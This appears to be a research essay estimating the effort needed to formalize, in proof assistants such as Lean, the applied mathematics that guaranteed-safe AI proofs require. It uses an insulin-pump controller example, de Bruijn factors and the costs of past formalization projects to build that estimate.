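# How long it would take to formalize the applied mathematics that guaranteed-safe AI needs

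## Which mathematics would guaranteed-safe AI need, and how much of it is missing from today's libraries?

Guaranteed-safe AI is a family of approaches to AI safety that aim to prove mathematically that an AI system stays within limits people have set for it. The proof relies on a model, which is a set of equations or rules for what happens in the world when the system acts. The usual definition comes from the position paper *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024), which argues against relying on tests alone because testers can miss failures. Testers spent several months on ChatGPT before its release, and users got around its safeguards within a day.

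Proofs about complicated systems are long, and people make mistakes in long proofs, so the proposal relies on computers to check them. A computer can check a proof only if every definition and step is written in a formal language. Most applied mathematics in textbooks and papers is written in ordinary prose and symbols, and formalizing it means rewriting it in a formal language. How long that would take depends first on how much there is to rewrite.

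### How a machine checks a proof

Proof assistants such as Lean, Rocq and Isabelle are programs in which people, and lately AI systems, write formal proofs. *Introduction to Mathlib* (Rothgang, 2026), a set of lecture slides from Bonn, describes the routine in Lean. You import the definitions and theorems you need, write a statement, and then prove it using tactics, which are commands that carry out common proof steps. Here is a small example.

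```lean
theorem square_not_negative (x : ℝ) : 0 ≤ x ^ 2 := by
  sorry
```

Everything before `:=` is the formal statement that the square of every real number x is at least zero. The formal proof belongs after it, but here there is only `sorry`, Lean's placeholder for a missing proof. Lean accepts the file with a warning, and later theorems can rely on the unproved one. This is useful while a project is unfinished but misleading if somebody counts the theorem as proved. Replacing `sorry` with the tactic `positivity` completes the proof.

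Tactics can be complicated and even buggy without doing harm, because they only produce a candidate proof. The kernel, a small part of the proof assistant, then accepts or rejects it. A reader who trusts the kernel need not trust the person or AI system that wrote the proof. Readers also don't have to rely on a single checker. The Lean Kernel Arena's *Test "mathlib"* runs alternative checkers over a 112-million-line export of Lean's entire mathematics library. Several accept all of it, and the fastest takes about a minute.

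Lean's kernel cannot check whether a statement means what its author intended. Subtraction of natural numbers in Lean stops at zero, so 3 − 5 equals 0. *Growing Mathlib* (Baanen, Ballard and colleagues, 2025) lists accidental use of this subtraction among the common mistakes. If an engineer wrote the requirement that a patient's blood glucose G never falls below 70 as 0 ≤ G − 70, with G a natural number, the inequality would hold for every G, and Lean would accept a proof of it even if the patient's glucose were dangerously low. People who formalize mathematics call the missing property faithfulness, which means that the formal statement matches the original.

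### Mathlib and its growth

Lean users usually import Mathlib, a library that the Lean community maintains as one connected whole because any part of mathematics might be useful to any other. By Rothgang's figures, it contained 285,000 theorems and 135,000 definitions from 770 contributors in August 2026. Lean generates many of those entries automatically from others. *Lean Census* (Asher and Pellegrino, 2026) counted only what an author had written and found 254,173 items in 2.358 million lines of code.

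Mathlib, the Lean mathematical library, has grown steadily. *The Lean mathematical library* (2019) recorded a rise from 15,000 to 140,000 lines over the first two years, with 73 contributors. Baanen and colleagues put the library at 1.9 million lines in August 2025. It grew by roughly 300,000 lines a year between 2019 and 2025, and has since grown by between 350,000 and 400,000 a year, or about a fifth of its size annually. Ilin (2026), in *Lean Pool*, calls the growth linear, and the figures roughly agree, since the library is more than ten times its 2019 size while the yearly addition has risen by perhaps a quarter. These rates are rough because people count lines differently. The 2019 figure leaves out blank lines and comments, and contributors in the Zulip Chat Archive (2025) found that the community's own statistics page gave a larger total than their count, probably because it included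 every file in the project. Human review of each addition limits growth, and *MathlibPR* (2026) cites the Mathlib Initiative's judgement that the review queue is the main constraint.

Other proof assistants have large libraries too. Baanen and colleagues report 3.7 million lines in the library of Mizar, the oldest of them, and 4.8 million in Isabelle's Archive of Formal Proofs, where about half the articles deal with particular algorithms. But a theorem in Isabelle is of limited use in Lean, because the two systems have different foundations and someone has to port the proof.

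AI systems also write libraries that get little or no line-by-line human review. One of these, Tau Ceti, builds on Mathlib and has 6.5 million lines, nearly three times as many as Mathlib. A theorem in Tau Ceti may not count as "available", however. Asher and Pellegrino found that AI-generated libraries mark 14 to 37% of their declarations as private, so that no other file can use them, against 1 to 4% in human-reviewed libraries. AI-generated proofs also keep more intermediate facts inside the proof, where other proofs can't use them. Mathlib's archive of one-off proofs does this too, so the purpose of a library probably explains part of that difference, but not the private declarations. The count below includes a theorem only if it is in a library that others can readily build on, which makes the gap larger than it would be if every machine-checked line counted.

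### World model, safety specification, verifier

Dalrymple and colleagues divide a safety guarantee into three parts. The world model describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings, and the safety specification describes mathematically which effects are acceptable. The verifier produces either a proof that the system meets the specification relative to the world model or a sound bound on the probability that it does. If the world model is wrong, a valid proof may not apply to the real world.

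"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" grades each part of its approach by how much safety it would give if it worked. Level 0 of the world-model scale has no model, and the assumptions are implicit in the training data. Level 1 is a trained black-box simulator. Level 3 is a set of probabilistic causal models that human experts have fully audited, and Level 4 models come with a proof that they are sound simplifications of fundamental physics. Verifiers run from Level 0 to Level 10, and only the top three levels give the strong guarantees that are the goal of the approach: a known bound on how much of the possible behaviour a test has covered, a sound bound on the probability of failure, and a proof short enough for people to read.

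The choice of level changes how much mathematics has to be formalized. A Level 3 model of a medical pump might be two equations that a physiologist has approved. A Level 4 model would need a formal derivation of those equations from chemistry, which would require a library of mathematical physics.

People are difficult to represent in most world models. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that anyone can build a model of human behaviour that is both accurate and readable. They suggest using nondeterminism instead, where the model lists everything a person might do without assigning probabilities, and the proof has to hold for every item on the list. This is cautious and often workable, but it requires mathematics that combines known probabilities with behaviour whose probabilities are unknown, and standard probability textbooks cover only known probabilities.

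### One controller, traced

An insulin pump makes a good small case. Physiologists describe blood glucose with what they call the minimal model, and a simplified version of it is enough here:

G′ = −(p + X)·G + 105p + D

X′ = −qX + su

G is the glucose concentration in milligrams per decilitre, X is the strength of insulin's effect, and D is the rate at which food adds glucose. The pump controls u, the insulin it delivers on top of a steady background dose. The constants p, q and s are positive and differ from patient to patient. With no food and no extra insulin, this patient's glucose settles at 105. The safety specification is that G stays between 70 and 180, a common clinical target.

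A formal proof that G stays within a range must first show that the equations have a solution, which a lecturer would cover in a sentence. The Picard–Lindelöf theorem gives exactly one solution to a differential equation on some interval, possibly a short one, provided the right-hand side is continuous in time and does not change too steeply with the state. Here the product X·G grows without limit, so the steepness condition holds only locally, and a separate argument has to show that the solution never runs off to infinity. X cannot go negative, because X′ = su ≥ 0 whenever X reaches zero. Hence G′ ≤ −pG + 105p + D, and G stays bounded as long as D does. The pump also changes its rate in jumps, so the right-hand side is not continuous in time, and the proof has to solve the equations between one pump decision and the next and join the pieces.

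The lower limit calls for an invariant set, a region the system cannot leave once inside. By Nagumo's theorem, under suitable conditions, a region is invariant if the motion does not head outward at any point of its boundary. The region here is G ≥ 70 with X between 0 and p/2. At G = 70, the first equation gives G′ ≥ 35p − 70X, which is at least zero when X ≤ p/2. At X = p/2, the second equation gives X′ ≤ 0 if the pump rate u is at most qp/(2s). So a fixed cap on the pump rate guarantees that this patient's glucose, in this model, never falls below 70.

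The drawback of the cap appears at the upper limit, G = 180, where glucose stops rising only if D is at most 75p + 180X. Since X is at most p/2, D can be no more than 165p. If food arrives faster than that, G will pass 180 whatever this pump does. A less conservative controller would need a curved region. Engineers describe such a region with a barrier function, a function of the state that is positive inside the region and whose rate of change rules out a crossing.

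Meals are also random, so a realistic specification bounds the probability of reaching an unsafe state. D becomes a random process and the equations become stochastic differential equations. To handle these, a library needs Brownian motion, the stochastic integral, a theorem that solutions exist (the product X·G breaks the usual textbook hypothesis here as well), and Itô's formula, which is the chain rule for such processes. It then needs a result about supermartingales, which are random quantities whose expected value never rises. If V is a non-negative function of the state, is at least 1 on every unsafe state, and is a supermartingale as the system runs, then the probability of ever reaching an unsafe state is at most the starting value of V. For example, if V starts at 0.001, the patient's risk is at most one in a thousand.

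Computers work in steps, and each step adds an error that the proof must bound. Suppose the pump reads its sensor every five minutes and the model limits the fall of glucose to 3 units a minute. A reading can then be 15 units too high by the time of the next one, so the controller has to treat 85 as its floor. The actual margin is larger because insulin already in the body keeps working after the pump stops.

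Simulation on a computer brings a worse problem. The standard error bound for Euler's method, the simplest way to step an equation forward, is (hM/2L)(e^(Lt) − 1), where h is the step size, M bounds the second derivative and L measures how steeply the right-hand side changes. With L at a modest 0.05 per minute and t at one day, the exponent is 72 and the factor in parentheses is about 10³¹, so the bound is correct but too large to be useful. A usable bound has to use the patient's tendency to return to 105, and such bounds tend to appear in specialist monographs on numerical analysis rather than in first courses.

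Replacing the fixed cap with a neural network would not remove the need for any of these theorems. In *Safeguarded AI*, the May 2026 thesis of a British research programme, Ammann grants that a closed-form proof that a network keeps a power grid stable may be out of reach. She favours neural certificates, in which one network controls the system and training also produces a certificate, such as the function V above, that a simple program can check. This removes most of the labour of finding a certificate. Somebody still has to formalize, once, the theorem that a valid certificate implies safety, along with the mathematics it depends on.

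### What belongs in a library and what does not

The pump needs three kinds of work, and the estimate covers only one of them, the reusable library. This library consists of Picard–Lindelöf, Nagumo's theorem, Itô's formula and the supermartingale bound. The same results apply to pumps, power grids and aircraft, so the community needs to formalize them only once.

The two equations, the region with X below p/2, and the proof that a pump rate of qp/(2s) keeps X there form the model of one particular system. Engineers have to redo this part for every product. It is short here, but it would be enormous for a national grid with thousands of generators and a market. A good library shortens the work a lot but doesn't eliminate it.

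Someone has to measure p, q and s in a patient, along with the sensor's error and the speed at which bread turns into blood glucose, and formalization does not shorten clinical trials. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that even a perfect model of physics could not settle whether a molecule is toxic to humans, because the answer depends on facts about human cells that only data can supply.

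It also does not remove the chance that the model is wrong. By their reasoning, if the model fails with probability at most ε in each step, a policy with a flawless proof is safe over n steps with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. The pump takes 105,120 five-minute steps in a year. If ε is one in a million, the guaranteed probability of safety over the year is about 90%.

### Twelve fields

The most detailed public list of the mathematics that such proofs would use comes from the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), the British government funder behind the programme Ammann directs. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2024), a call for proposals, asked for formal languages that can express ordinary, partial, stochastic and jump-diffusion differential equations; Markov chains and Markov decision processes; stochastic games, including those with very many players; hybrid systems, which mix continuous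 motion with sudden switches; Petri nets, a notation for concurrent processes; and many probabilistic models, from Bayesian networks to language models. It also asked for world models that can combine probability with nondeterminism and be composed with one another. The call listed certificates these languages might check, including barrier functions, supermartingales, and algebraic certificates from optimization.

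By May 2026 the goal had become more general. Ammann argues against choosing a single modelling language and wants a common framework that accommodates all of them, with state spaces that may be infinite, or even infinite-dimensional. The possible applications she lists include medical-device controllers, energy dispatch, epidemiology and climate prediction.

ARIA's list names or implies eight of the twelve fields in the table below: ordinary and partial differential equations, stochastic processes and calculus, hybrid systems, decision processes and games, and, through the certificates, control theory and optimization. The other four are numerical analysis, needed because computers calculate in discrete steps; statistical learning theory, because some components learn from data; dynamical systems, because safety concerns long-run behaviour; and mathematical physics, because of Level 4 world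 models.

The evidence on what libraries contain is uneven. Rothgang lists 23 well-known theorems, and as far as he knew in August 2026, all but three had been formalized. The exceptions were Fermat's Last Theorem, which was in progress, and two results in dynamical systems. The named theorems in the rows on differential equations and dynamical systems come from his list, though he does not say which proof assistant has which. Several other entries in the middle column come from Lean Pool, an archive that Ilin runs with AI agents and that excludes any project containing a `sorry`. The remaining entries reflect the general state of reviewed libraries around 2025. The right-hand column is a judgement about what safety proofs would need, made without searching the code, and the AI-written libraries may already contain some of it.

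| Field | Available in some library | Still wanted |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary differential equations | Picard–Lindelöf theorem; flows and verified solvers in Isabelle | Stability theory; switched inputs; equations with delays |
| Partial differential equations | Cauchy–Kovalevskaya theorem; Navier–Stokes and Euler blow-up proofs in Lean Pool | A working theory of Sobolev spaces; existence and regularity for heat, wave and transport equations on bounded regions |
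| Stochastic processes | Discrete-time martingales and Markov kernels in Mathlib | Continuous-time Markov processes; jump processes; queues |
| Stochastic calculus | A Lean project on Brownian motion and stochastic integrals, under way in August 2026 | Itô's formula in general form; stochastic equations under hypotheses that real controllers meet |
| Control theory | LaSalle's invariance principle in Rocq | A connected Lean library of Lyapunov and barrier theorems; robust and optimal control |
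| Hybrid systems | The specialized prover KeYmaera X; related theories in Isabelle | Random switching; rules for combining many components |
| Optimization | Convex sets and functions in Mathlib; interior-point linear programming in Lean Pool | General duality; semidefinite programming; convergence rates |
| Numerical analysis | Floating-point arithmetic in Rocq | Error bounds for finite-element and time-stepping methods, above all over long horizons |
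| Statistical learning theory | Concentration inequalities in Mathlib; language generation in the limit in Lean Pool | Generalization bounds, especially for data that arrive in sequence |
| Dynamical systems | Poincaré–Bendixson, Poincaré recurrence and Birkhoff's ergodic theorem | Denjoy's theorem and the Herman–Yoccoz theorem; stable manifolds; bifurcations |
| Mathematical physics | PhysLib, a reviewed Lean library of 207,000 lines | Continuum mechanics; power networks; proofs that link one scale to the next |
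| Markov decision processes and games | Markov decision processes with rewards in Isabelle | Partial observation; continuous states; stochastic and mean-field games |

The row on partial differential equations shows why a famous theorem is a poor guide to coverage. Lean Pool's project on Navier–Stokes and Euler, the equations of fluid flow, contains 48,626 declarations and reaches a result at the frontier of research. But the project aimed at that one result, so it may not contain the far more ordinary results an engineer would need to bound the temperature in a pipe.

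Textbooks are the better guide because they contain the ordinary material. *Formalizing Mathematics at Scale*, a set of June 2026 slides from Meta, presents Atlas, a library in which AI agents formalized 26 textbooks. The slides describe Mathlib's coverage as "broad but uneven", with algebra strong and large gaps in differential geometry. Atlas covers analysis, algebra, geometry, topology, combinatorics and probability. Two of those subjects border on the twelve fields, but the slides mention no textbook on control, numerical analysis or stochastic calculus. Meta also says the output is below Mathlib's standard and needs human curation.

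### Counting the gap

We measure the missing mathematics in units of 400 textbook pages, called textbook equivalents. We assume that each of the twelve fields lacks between one and four textbook equivalents.

| Case | Per field | Textbook equivalents | Pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 1 | 12 | 4,800 |
| Middle | 2.5 | 30 | 12,000 |
| High | 4 | 48 | 19,200 |

These figures are assumptions made for this estimate, not measurements. One textbook per field covers about as much as a first graduate course. Four would add specialist volumes, such as one with an error bound that holds over a full day of insulin dosing. A flat rate is wrong for any single field, because partial differential equations probably need more than four textbooks and Markov decision processes could need only one.

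Several things could lower the count. The fields overlap, since stochastic differential equations appear in books on stochastic calculus, control and hybrid systems. If a quarter of the middle case is repetition, 30 falls to about 23. A narrower goal would lower the count much further. The insulin pump needs at most five of the fields, and only a fraction of a textbook in each. If Tau Ceti's 6.5 million lines turned out to contain much of the right-hand column in a form that others could use, even the low case might be too high. It would be tedious but feasible to check, by searching the libraries for every theorem in a standard textbook from each field.

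Other considerations raise the estimate. ARIA's list contains Petri nets, probabilistic graphical models and the temporal logics used to write specifications, and none of these has its own row in the table. Counting them as three more fields at the middle rate would add seven or eight textbook equivalents. Some of the necessary mathematics is also too new for textbooks. The theory that combines probability with nondeterminism and most of what is known about neural certificates are still in research papers. Definitions in those papers differ between research groups, and someone would have to choose among them before formalizing anything.

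## How does the de Bruijn factor turn textbook pages into years of work?

To convert missing pages into years, we need to know how much formal text a page of ordinary mathematics becomes and how long people take to write that much formal text. The expansion from ordinary to formal text is called the de Bruijn factor, after N. G. de Bruijn, the Dutch mathematician who led Automath, one of the earliest projects to check proofs by computer.

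In a 1980 survey of Automath, de Bruijn reported that translating very careful mathematics into Automath might make it 10 or 20 times longer, but that this "loss factor" stayed constant as the translators moved further into a book. If the ratio rose with every chapter, a ratio measured in chapter 1 would be useless for chapter 10, and nobody could estimate the work in a textbook by multiplying its pages by a fixed number. L. S. van Benthem Jutting, who translated the whole of Landau's *Grundlagen der Analysis* into Automath, also claimed that the ratio could stay constant. According to *Formalising Ordinal Partition Relations Using Isabelle/HOL* (2020), his highest figure was 6.4, for the chapter that constructs the real numbers.

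In 2000 the Dutch computer scientist Freek Wiedijk turned de Bruijn's remark into a measurement in *The De Bruijn Factor*. He divided the file size of the formal text by that of the ordinary text, typed in TeX, the typesetting language most mathematicians use. But raw file sizes also depend on things unrelated to the mathematics. The double arrow for "if and only if" takes 15 characters in TeX but may take three in a proof assistant. Indenting with tabs instead of spaces makes the indentation an eighth of the size. Before dividing, Wiedijk therefore compressed both files with gzip, a program that shrinks files by removing repetition. He called the ratio of the compressed sizes the intrinsic de Bruijn factor and the ratio of the raw sizes the apparent one.

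The TeX file of Landau's book is 189 kilobytes and its formalization is 736, an apparent factor of 3.9. Compressed, they are 42 and 155 kilobytes, an intrinsic factor of 3.7. Wiedijk concluded that the two factors are generally about the same, but his own figures for two texts in the proof assistant Mizar don't really support this (4.6 apparent against 3.1 intrinsic, and 6.7 against 4.1). Many later sources count lines instead, often because they don't have the TeX file, so their factors are only loosely comparable with his.

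Wiedijk's web page *The "de Bruijn factor"*, last updated in 2012, lists these intrinsic factors.

| Ordinary text | Length | System | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landau, *Grundlagen der Analysis* | whole book | Automath | 3.7 |
| A paper on the topology of digital images | one section | Mizar | 3.1 |
| *A Compendium of Continuous Lattices* | 4 pages | Mizar | 4.1 |
| Knopp, on infinite series | 3 pages | HOL | 3.7 |
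| Engelking, *General Topology* | 1 page | HOL | 3.7 |
| Cohen, *Computability and Logic* | 4 pages | HOL | 4.1 |
| A proof about orderings of multisets | 1 page | HOL; Isabelle | 1.3; 1.1 |
| Whyburn, *Topological Analysis* | 1 page | HOL | 8.8 |
| Nathanson, *Additive Number Theory* | 1 page | HOL | 0.44 |

Six of the ten figures lie between 3.1 and 4.1, and the other four run from 0.44 to 8.8. Wiedijk suspects that the factor is often near four because people choose texts whose difficulty suits their system. That would make it less reliable for estimating the work of building a library, which has to include the awkward pages too. The sample is also small. Apart from Landau's book, it comes to about twenty pages, and only Knopp's three on infinite series are close to the analysis that a proof about an insulin pump would use.

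### The price of a standard library

At about the same time, Wiedijk's *Estimating the Cost of a Standard Library for a Mathematical Proof Checker* used the factor to estimate the work needed to build a basic library of formal mathematics. He thought people would start formalizing routinely once a library contained what working mathematicians take for granted, and he used the undergraduate degree to approximate that. The six Dutch universities with mathematics degrees taught almost exactly the same twelve subjects: algebra, analysis, calculus, combinatorics, complex variables, differential equations, geometry, integration, linear algebra, logic, probability and topology. These are not the twelve applied fields of the previous section, although differential equations appear in both lists.

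His formula is a single multiplication:

12 subjects × 400 pages × 3 kilobytes per page × 4 × 2.5 person-years per megabyte ≈ 140 person-years

Twelve textbooks of 400 pages each make 4,800 pages, or 14,400 kilobytes of ordinary text. With a de Bruijn factor of 4, the formal version is four times as long, at 57,600 kilobytes or about 56 megabytes. At 2.5 person-years per megabyte, formalizing all twelve would take about 140 person-years. One textbook would take about 12 person-years, which Wiedijk also expresses as the formalizing work of six doctoral students. The estimate leaves out the work of building the proof assistant itself.

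The 2.5 person-years per megabyte is a rough average of two rates. A group in Nijmegen took about 3 person-years to write 1 megabyte when formalizing a proof of the fundamental theorem of algebra, which says that every non-constant polynomial has a root in the complex numbers. The average article in the Mizar library was 70 kilobytes long and took about a month to write, or a month and a half with later revisions. The longer time works out to roughly 2 person-years per megabyte.

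Wiedijk compares his method to Drake's equation, which estimates the number of alien civilizations by multiplying a string of guesses, and says his inputs are based on solid experience. That is partly true of the 2.5 and the 4, but he calls the 400 pages a guess. Because the inputs are multiplied, an error in any of them changes the total by the same proportion. With a factor of 10 instead of 4, the same library would take 350 person-years.

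He also mentions that the Mizar library's 700 articles took about 90 person-years. That figure is probably the same rate multiplied out rather than a second check on it, since 700 articles at a month and a half each is 88 person-years.

### The Jordan curve theorem

Wiedijk himself warned about the estimate, citing the Jordan curve theorem, which states that a closed curve that never crosses itself divides the plane into an inside and an outside. He says a textbook on complex variables probably passes over it in a few lines. By his formula, formalizing five lines of text should take less than a day of work.

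People in the Mizar project had been formalizing the theorem since 1992. When Wiedijk wrote, they had produced about 30 articles and spent around 4 person-years, a third of the time he budgeted for the entire textbook, and still hadn't finished. He granted that they would probably have finished already with a more abstract proof. Thomas Hales later completed a proof in the system HOL Light, as Avigad, Donnelly and colleagues note in *A formally verified proof of the prime number theorem* (2006).

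The theorem is hard to formalize because it depends on facts about continuous curves that seem too obvious to prove. A textbook can leave readers to see these facts in a picture, but a formal proof has to establish them. The proof that the insulin pump's equations have a solution has the same problem to a lesser degree.

### How the estimate looks after Mathlib

Wiedijk repeated the estimate in 2007 as "more than a hundred man-years" for all of undergraduate mathematics. He added that he would believe in a well-organized library with many contributors when he saw one. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London and a leading promoter of Lean, discussed the passage in *QED manifesto revisited* (2020). By then Mathlib was three years old and had become such a library, but Buzzard named complex analysis as the big hole in its first- and second-year material.

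The estimate of 140 person-years could be tested against the hours that Mathlib's contributors have worked, but there seems to be no published count of those hours. The Linux Foundation's *Proof Assistant Libraries* gives Mathlib a "software value" of $56 million without showing the calculation. Other sites estimate the cost of software from its line count. Open Hub's *Estimated Cost* puts a program of 2.05 million lines, unrelated to Mathlib but not much smaller, at 584 person-years. At Wiedijk's rate, Mathlib's 2.36 million lines would take 250 person-years, assuming that a line of Lean averages 45 characters, which makes about 100 megabytes in total. Neither 584 nor 250 can test the estimate, because both are calculated from the size of the code, and it is unclear whether size predicts work.

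On the same assumption, Mathlib grew past the 56 megabytes of Wiedijk's whole library at about 1.3 million lines, around 2023, but it still lacked part of the undergraduate curriculum. *What's missing in Mathlib?* (Kudryashov, 2024) lists when some standard results were added. Rolle's theorem, which students meet in a first calculus course, was added in December 2019, the second half of the fundamental theorem of calculus in January 2021, and the existence of solutions to ordinary differential equations in November 2021.

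In early 2026, the Lean community's *Missing undergraduate mathematics in mathlib*, which takes its topics from the French curriculum, still included Euler's method and its convergence, Monte Carlo integration, Lagrange multipliers, the linearization theorem for the stability of equilibria, and solutions of the heat and wave equations. A safety proof for a controller could easily need any of these. This list overstates the gap somewhat. Kirkpatrick (2025), in *Question about Undergraduate mathematics in mathlib*, found the special linear group on the list although Mathlib already had it, and Kim Morrison replied that the list is often out of date.

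*Formalising Undergraduate Mathematics* (Buzzard, 2020) gives several reasons, mostly unrelated to hours per page, why the easy material took so long to formalize. When Buzzard began formalizing his first-year course, sines and cosines were essentially impossible in Lean. Experts told him the right way to get the Riemann integral, which first-year students learn, was to build a much more general theory of integration first, and that ruled out most of his undergraduate volunteers. Meanwhile, he and a few students formalized schemes, a master's-level topic in algebraic geometry, in about three months of on-and-off work. Undergraduate material was also unpublishable and unfunded, so computer scientists had little reason to formalize it, and research mathematicians weren't interested.

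Wiedijk had seen a similar pattern in Mizar. Its 700 articles came to about 49 megabytes, nearly the size of the library he was estimating, but most of them covered topics outside it. His estimate of 140 person-years assumes that people work through textbooks in order, which Mathlib's volunteers mostly didn't do. Anyone planning to fill the applied gap with volunteers should expect to need far more formal text than 4 times the textbook pages, or else to pay somebody to write the dull chapters.

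### Where the factor misleads

The factor depends heavily on what the library already contains. *A Mechanised Proof of Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems using Nominal Isabelle* (2021) reports about 12,400 lines for a source of 30 pages, a factor of 12. Much of the excess came from proving facts that the source doesn't mention, such as that the numerical codes for formulas behave correctly. The factor was 8.4 for the first theorem alone, once the preliminaries were in place. *A Formalisation of a Special Case of the Union-Closed Conjecture in Isabelle/HOL* (2026) reports a factor below 1, even though 53 of the formalization's 240 lines prove things the original paper skipped. It attributes the low factor to good automation and an existing library for the background theory.

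Wiedijk's measurements also benefited from earlier work. One of the two people who formalized his four pages on continuous lattices mentioned in *Length of formalizations*, a mailing-list message from around the end of 1999, that the earlier material in the book was already available to them. So the factor of 4.1 covers only those four pages and takes everything before them as given. This is fine for estimating the work in a whole book, since the estimate also counts the earlier pages, but it leaves out whatever the book assumes from elsewhere.

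A good library also contains text with no counterpart in any textbook. When somebody defines a new object in Lean, they usually add dozens of small lemmas about how it behaves with addition, limits and so on, so that others can use it without going back to the definition. Buzzard (2020), in *de Bruijn factor of Lean?*, raised this as a difficulty in measuring the factor. Mario Carneiro, another Lean contributor, answered that such code should generally not count unless it is also in the informal text. That is sensible for comparing proof assistants, but somebody has to write the code, so an estimate of the time needed has to include it. *A correspondence problem for mathematical proof* (2026) counts about 100 theorems, numbered formulas and definitions in the ordinary proof of the polynomial Freiman–Ruzsa conjecture, a result in combinatorics, and at least ten times as many declarations in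 the formal proof. For the proof of the densest sphere packing in eight dimensions, it counts roughly 97 in the ordinary version and 1,362 in the formal one.

The de Bruijn factor depends on how both the formal proof and the informal text are written. A research paper that only sketches its argument makes the denominator small, which raises the factor. *Irrationality and Transcendence Criteria for Infinite Series in Isabelle/HOL* (2021) gives factors of about 13, 21 and 25, counting lines, for results from three published papers. Zhao's fuller exposition of two theorems in combinatorics gave a factor of about 4 in *Formalising Szemerédi's Regularity Lemma and Roth's Theorem on Arithmetic Progressions in Isabelle/HOL* (2022). The numerator varies with the system. *Formalization of the prime number theorem and Dirichlet's theorem* (2016) estimates factors of 7.67 for the first theorem and 19.9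 for the second in Metamath, which stores every step of a proof where most systems store short instructions for finding it. The numerator also depends on whether comments are counted. Bryan Gin-ge Chen, answering Buzzard, measured a factor of 5.12 for one Lean proof, and 3.42 after deleting the comments.

The de Bruijn factor depends heavily on the kind of mathematics, and it may be high for applied mathematics. When Avigad and colleagues formalized the prime number theorem, two and a half textbook pages on one identity became 13 pages of formal proof, a ratio of about 5. The last five pages of the textbook proof became 89, a ratio of about 18. Those last pages consist largely of inequalities with logarithms, fractions and rounding, and many steps that a reader does mentally had to be written out by hand. One such step was that (1 + ε/(3(C + 3)))·n < Kx when n ≤ (K/2)x, C is positive and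 ε is between 0 and 1. Multiplying inequalities requires proving that the relevant terms are positive, so the proofs repeated the same sign checks many times. Error bounds for numerical methods are full of steps like this. Automation has improved since 2006, and Lean's `positivity` tactic now does many of the sign checks, so the ratio would probably be lower than 18 today.

### Days per page

Wiedijk's second rate, 2.5 person-years per megabyte, estimates effort from the size of the formal text. Avigad and colleagues recorded both size and time, and the two were not proportional. Avigad formalized three and a half pages in three and a half days, writing 1,600 lines, and then the final five pages in about five days, writing 4,000 lines. He covered about one textbook page a day in both cases but wrote nearly twice as many lines per day in the second, so the number of textbook pages predicted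 his time better than the number of formal lines did.

Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician and cryptographer, came to a similar view of line counts by timing himself. His *Papers with computer-checked proofs* (2025) reports a few weeks of proof writing for each of four papers, although one proof ran to 2,150 lines and another to 9,951. He calls line counts "terribly misleading" because a reader who hears 9,951 lines doesn't imagine a few weeks of work. *FormaTheoria* (2026) warns that line counts from different proof assistants are not comparable at all.

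It may therefore be better to estimate the time per page directly, without the factor. Bernstein quotes two such rates. Hales wrote in 2008 that the standard benchmark was a week per textbook page, and Avigad and Harrison wrote in 2014 that an expert in ideal circumstances could formalize half a page to a page in a long, uninterrupted day. At 220 working days a year, the rates compare as follows.

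| Rate | Working time per page | Person-years per 400 pages |
|---|---|---|
| Wiedijk, around 2000 | 6.4 days | 12 |
| Hales, 2008 | 1 week | 9 |
| Avigad and Harrison, 2014 | 1 to 2 days | 1.8 to 3.6 |

Better software probably explains part of the drop, but the rates were also measured differently. Avigad reached a page a day only near the end of his project, after he and his colleagues had built the supporting libraries, and he counted only full eight-hour days of formalizing. Wiedijk's rate for Mizar includes later revisions. The slower rates seem the safer guide for material that nobody has formalized before.

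The method's estimates are much more uncertain for research papers, which vary more than textbooks. *Formalizing all indexed mathematics as a benchmark for general reasoning* (2026) multiplies 4.5 million papers by 0.5 to 50 person-months each and gets between 188,000 and 18.8 million person-years, without accounting for help from AI. Bernstein's few weeks per paper would be near the bottom of the per-paper range, but he was formalizing his own theorems, which he already understood, and had most of the background he needed. He has not formalized the theorems in two of his other recent papers, and he estimates that extending a proof assistant's library to cover the background would take a few months for each.

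## What did large formalizations cost when people wrote every line?

Rates such as a page a day come from short stretches of work by experts who already had the background they needed. Large projects also have to deal with missing libraries, new recruits, and mistakes in the source proofs, so they are a useful check on those rates. But few of the teams recorded how much time they spent.

### Six famous theorems

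The best-known projects each formalized one hard theorem. The four colour theorem states that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring regions differ. The odd order theorem states that every finite group with an odd number of elements is solvable, which roughly means that it can be built from commutative groups. The Kepler conjecture states that no arrangement of equal balls fills space more densely than a grocer's pyramid of oranges. The Liquid Tensor Experiment checked a theorem by Dustin Clausen and Peter Scholze that lets mathematicians treat parts of analysis with algebraic methods. Sphere eversion turns a sphere inside out smoothly, letting it pass through itself but not crease. The formalized version of Carleson's theorem states that the Fourier series of a continuous periodic function converges to the function at almost every point.

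| Theorem | System | Source pages | Formal lines | People | Calendar time | Person-years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four colour | Rocq | – | – | Georges Gonthier | finished 2004 | – |
| Odd order | Rocq | about 250 | about 40,000 | 15 authors | six years, to 2012 | – |
| Kepler conjecture | HOL Light, Isabelle | 300 | about 500,000 | 22 authors | 2003 to 2014 | about 20 |
| Liquid Tensor Experiment | Lean | – | – | about a dozen mathematicians, several computer scientists | December 2020 to July 2022 | – |
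| Sphere eversion | Lean | – | – | 3 authors | paper in 2022 | – |
| Carleson | Lean | 30 | 35,600 | 14 authors, 14 helpers | June 2024 to July 2025 | – |

A dash means the figure isn't in the works cited here. The four colour row comes from Hales's 2008 survey, *Formal Proof*. The page and line counts for the odd order theorem come from its team's 2013 paper, via a mailing-list message from Frédéric Blanqui that Wehr (2018) reproduces in *blow-up factor*. The figures for the three Lean projects come from Commelin and Topaz (2023), *Abstraction boundaries and spec driven development in pure mathematics*; Massot, van Doorn and Nash (2022), *Formalising the h-principle and sphere eversion*; and Becker, de Frutos-Fernández and colleagues (2026), *Formalizing Carleson's Theorem in Lean*. Becker and colleagues used AI mostly to search for existing results, so the Carleson project may be one of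 the last of its size that people wrote by hand.

Only the Kepler project, known as Flyspeck, has a figure in person-years. *The Formal Proof of the Kepler Conjecture* (Hales, 2024) estimates 20 work-years for about half a million lines. That estimate may not be independent of Hales's 2008 forecast, made six years before the project ended, that it might take as many as 20 work-years. The official account, *A formal proof of the Kepler conjecture* (Hales, Adams and colleagues, 2015), gives no total.

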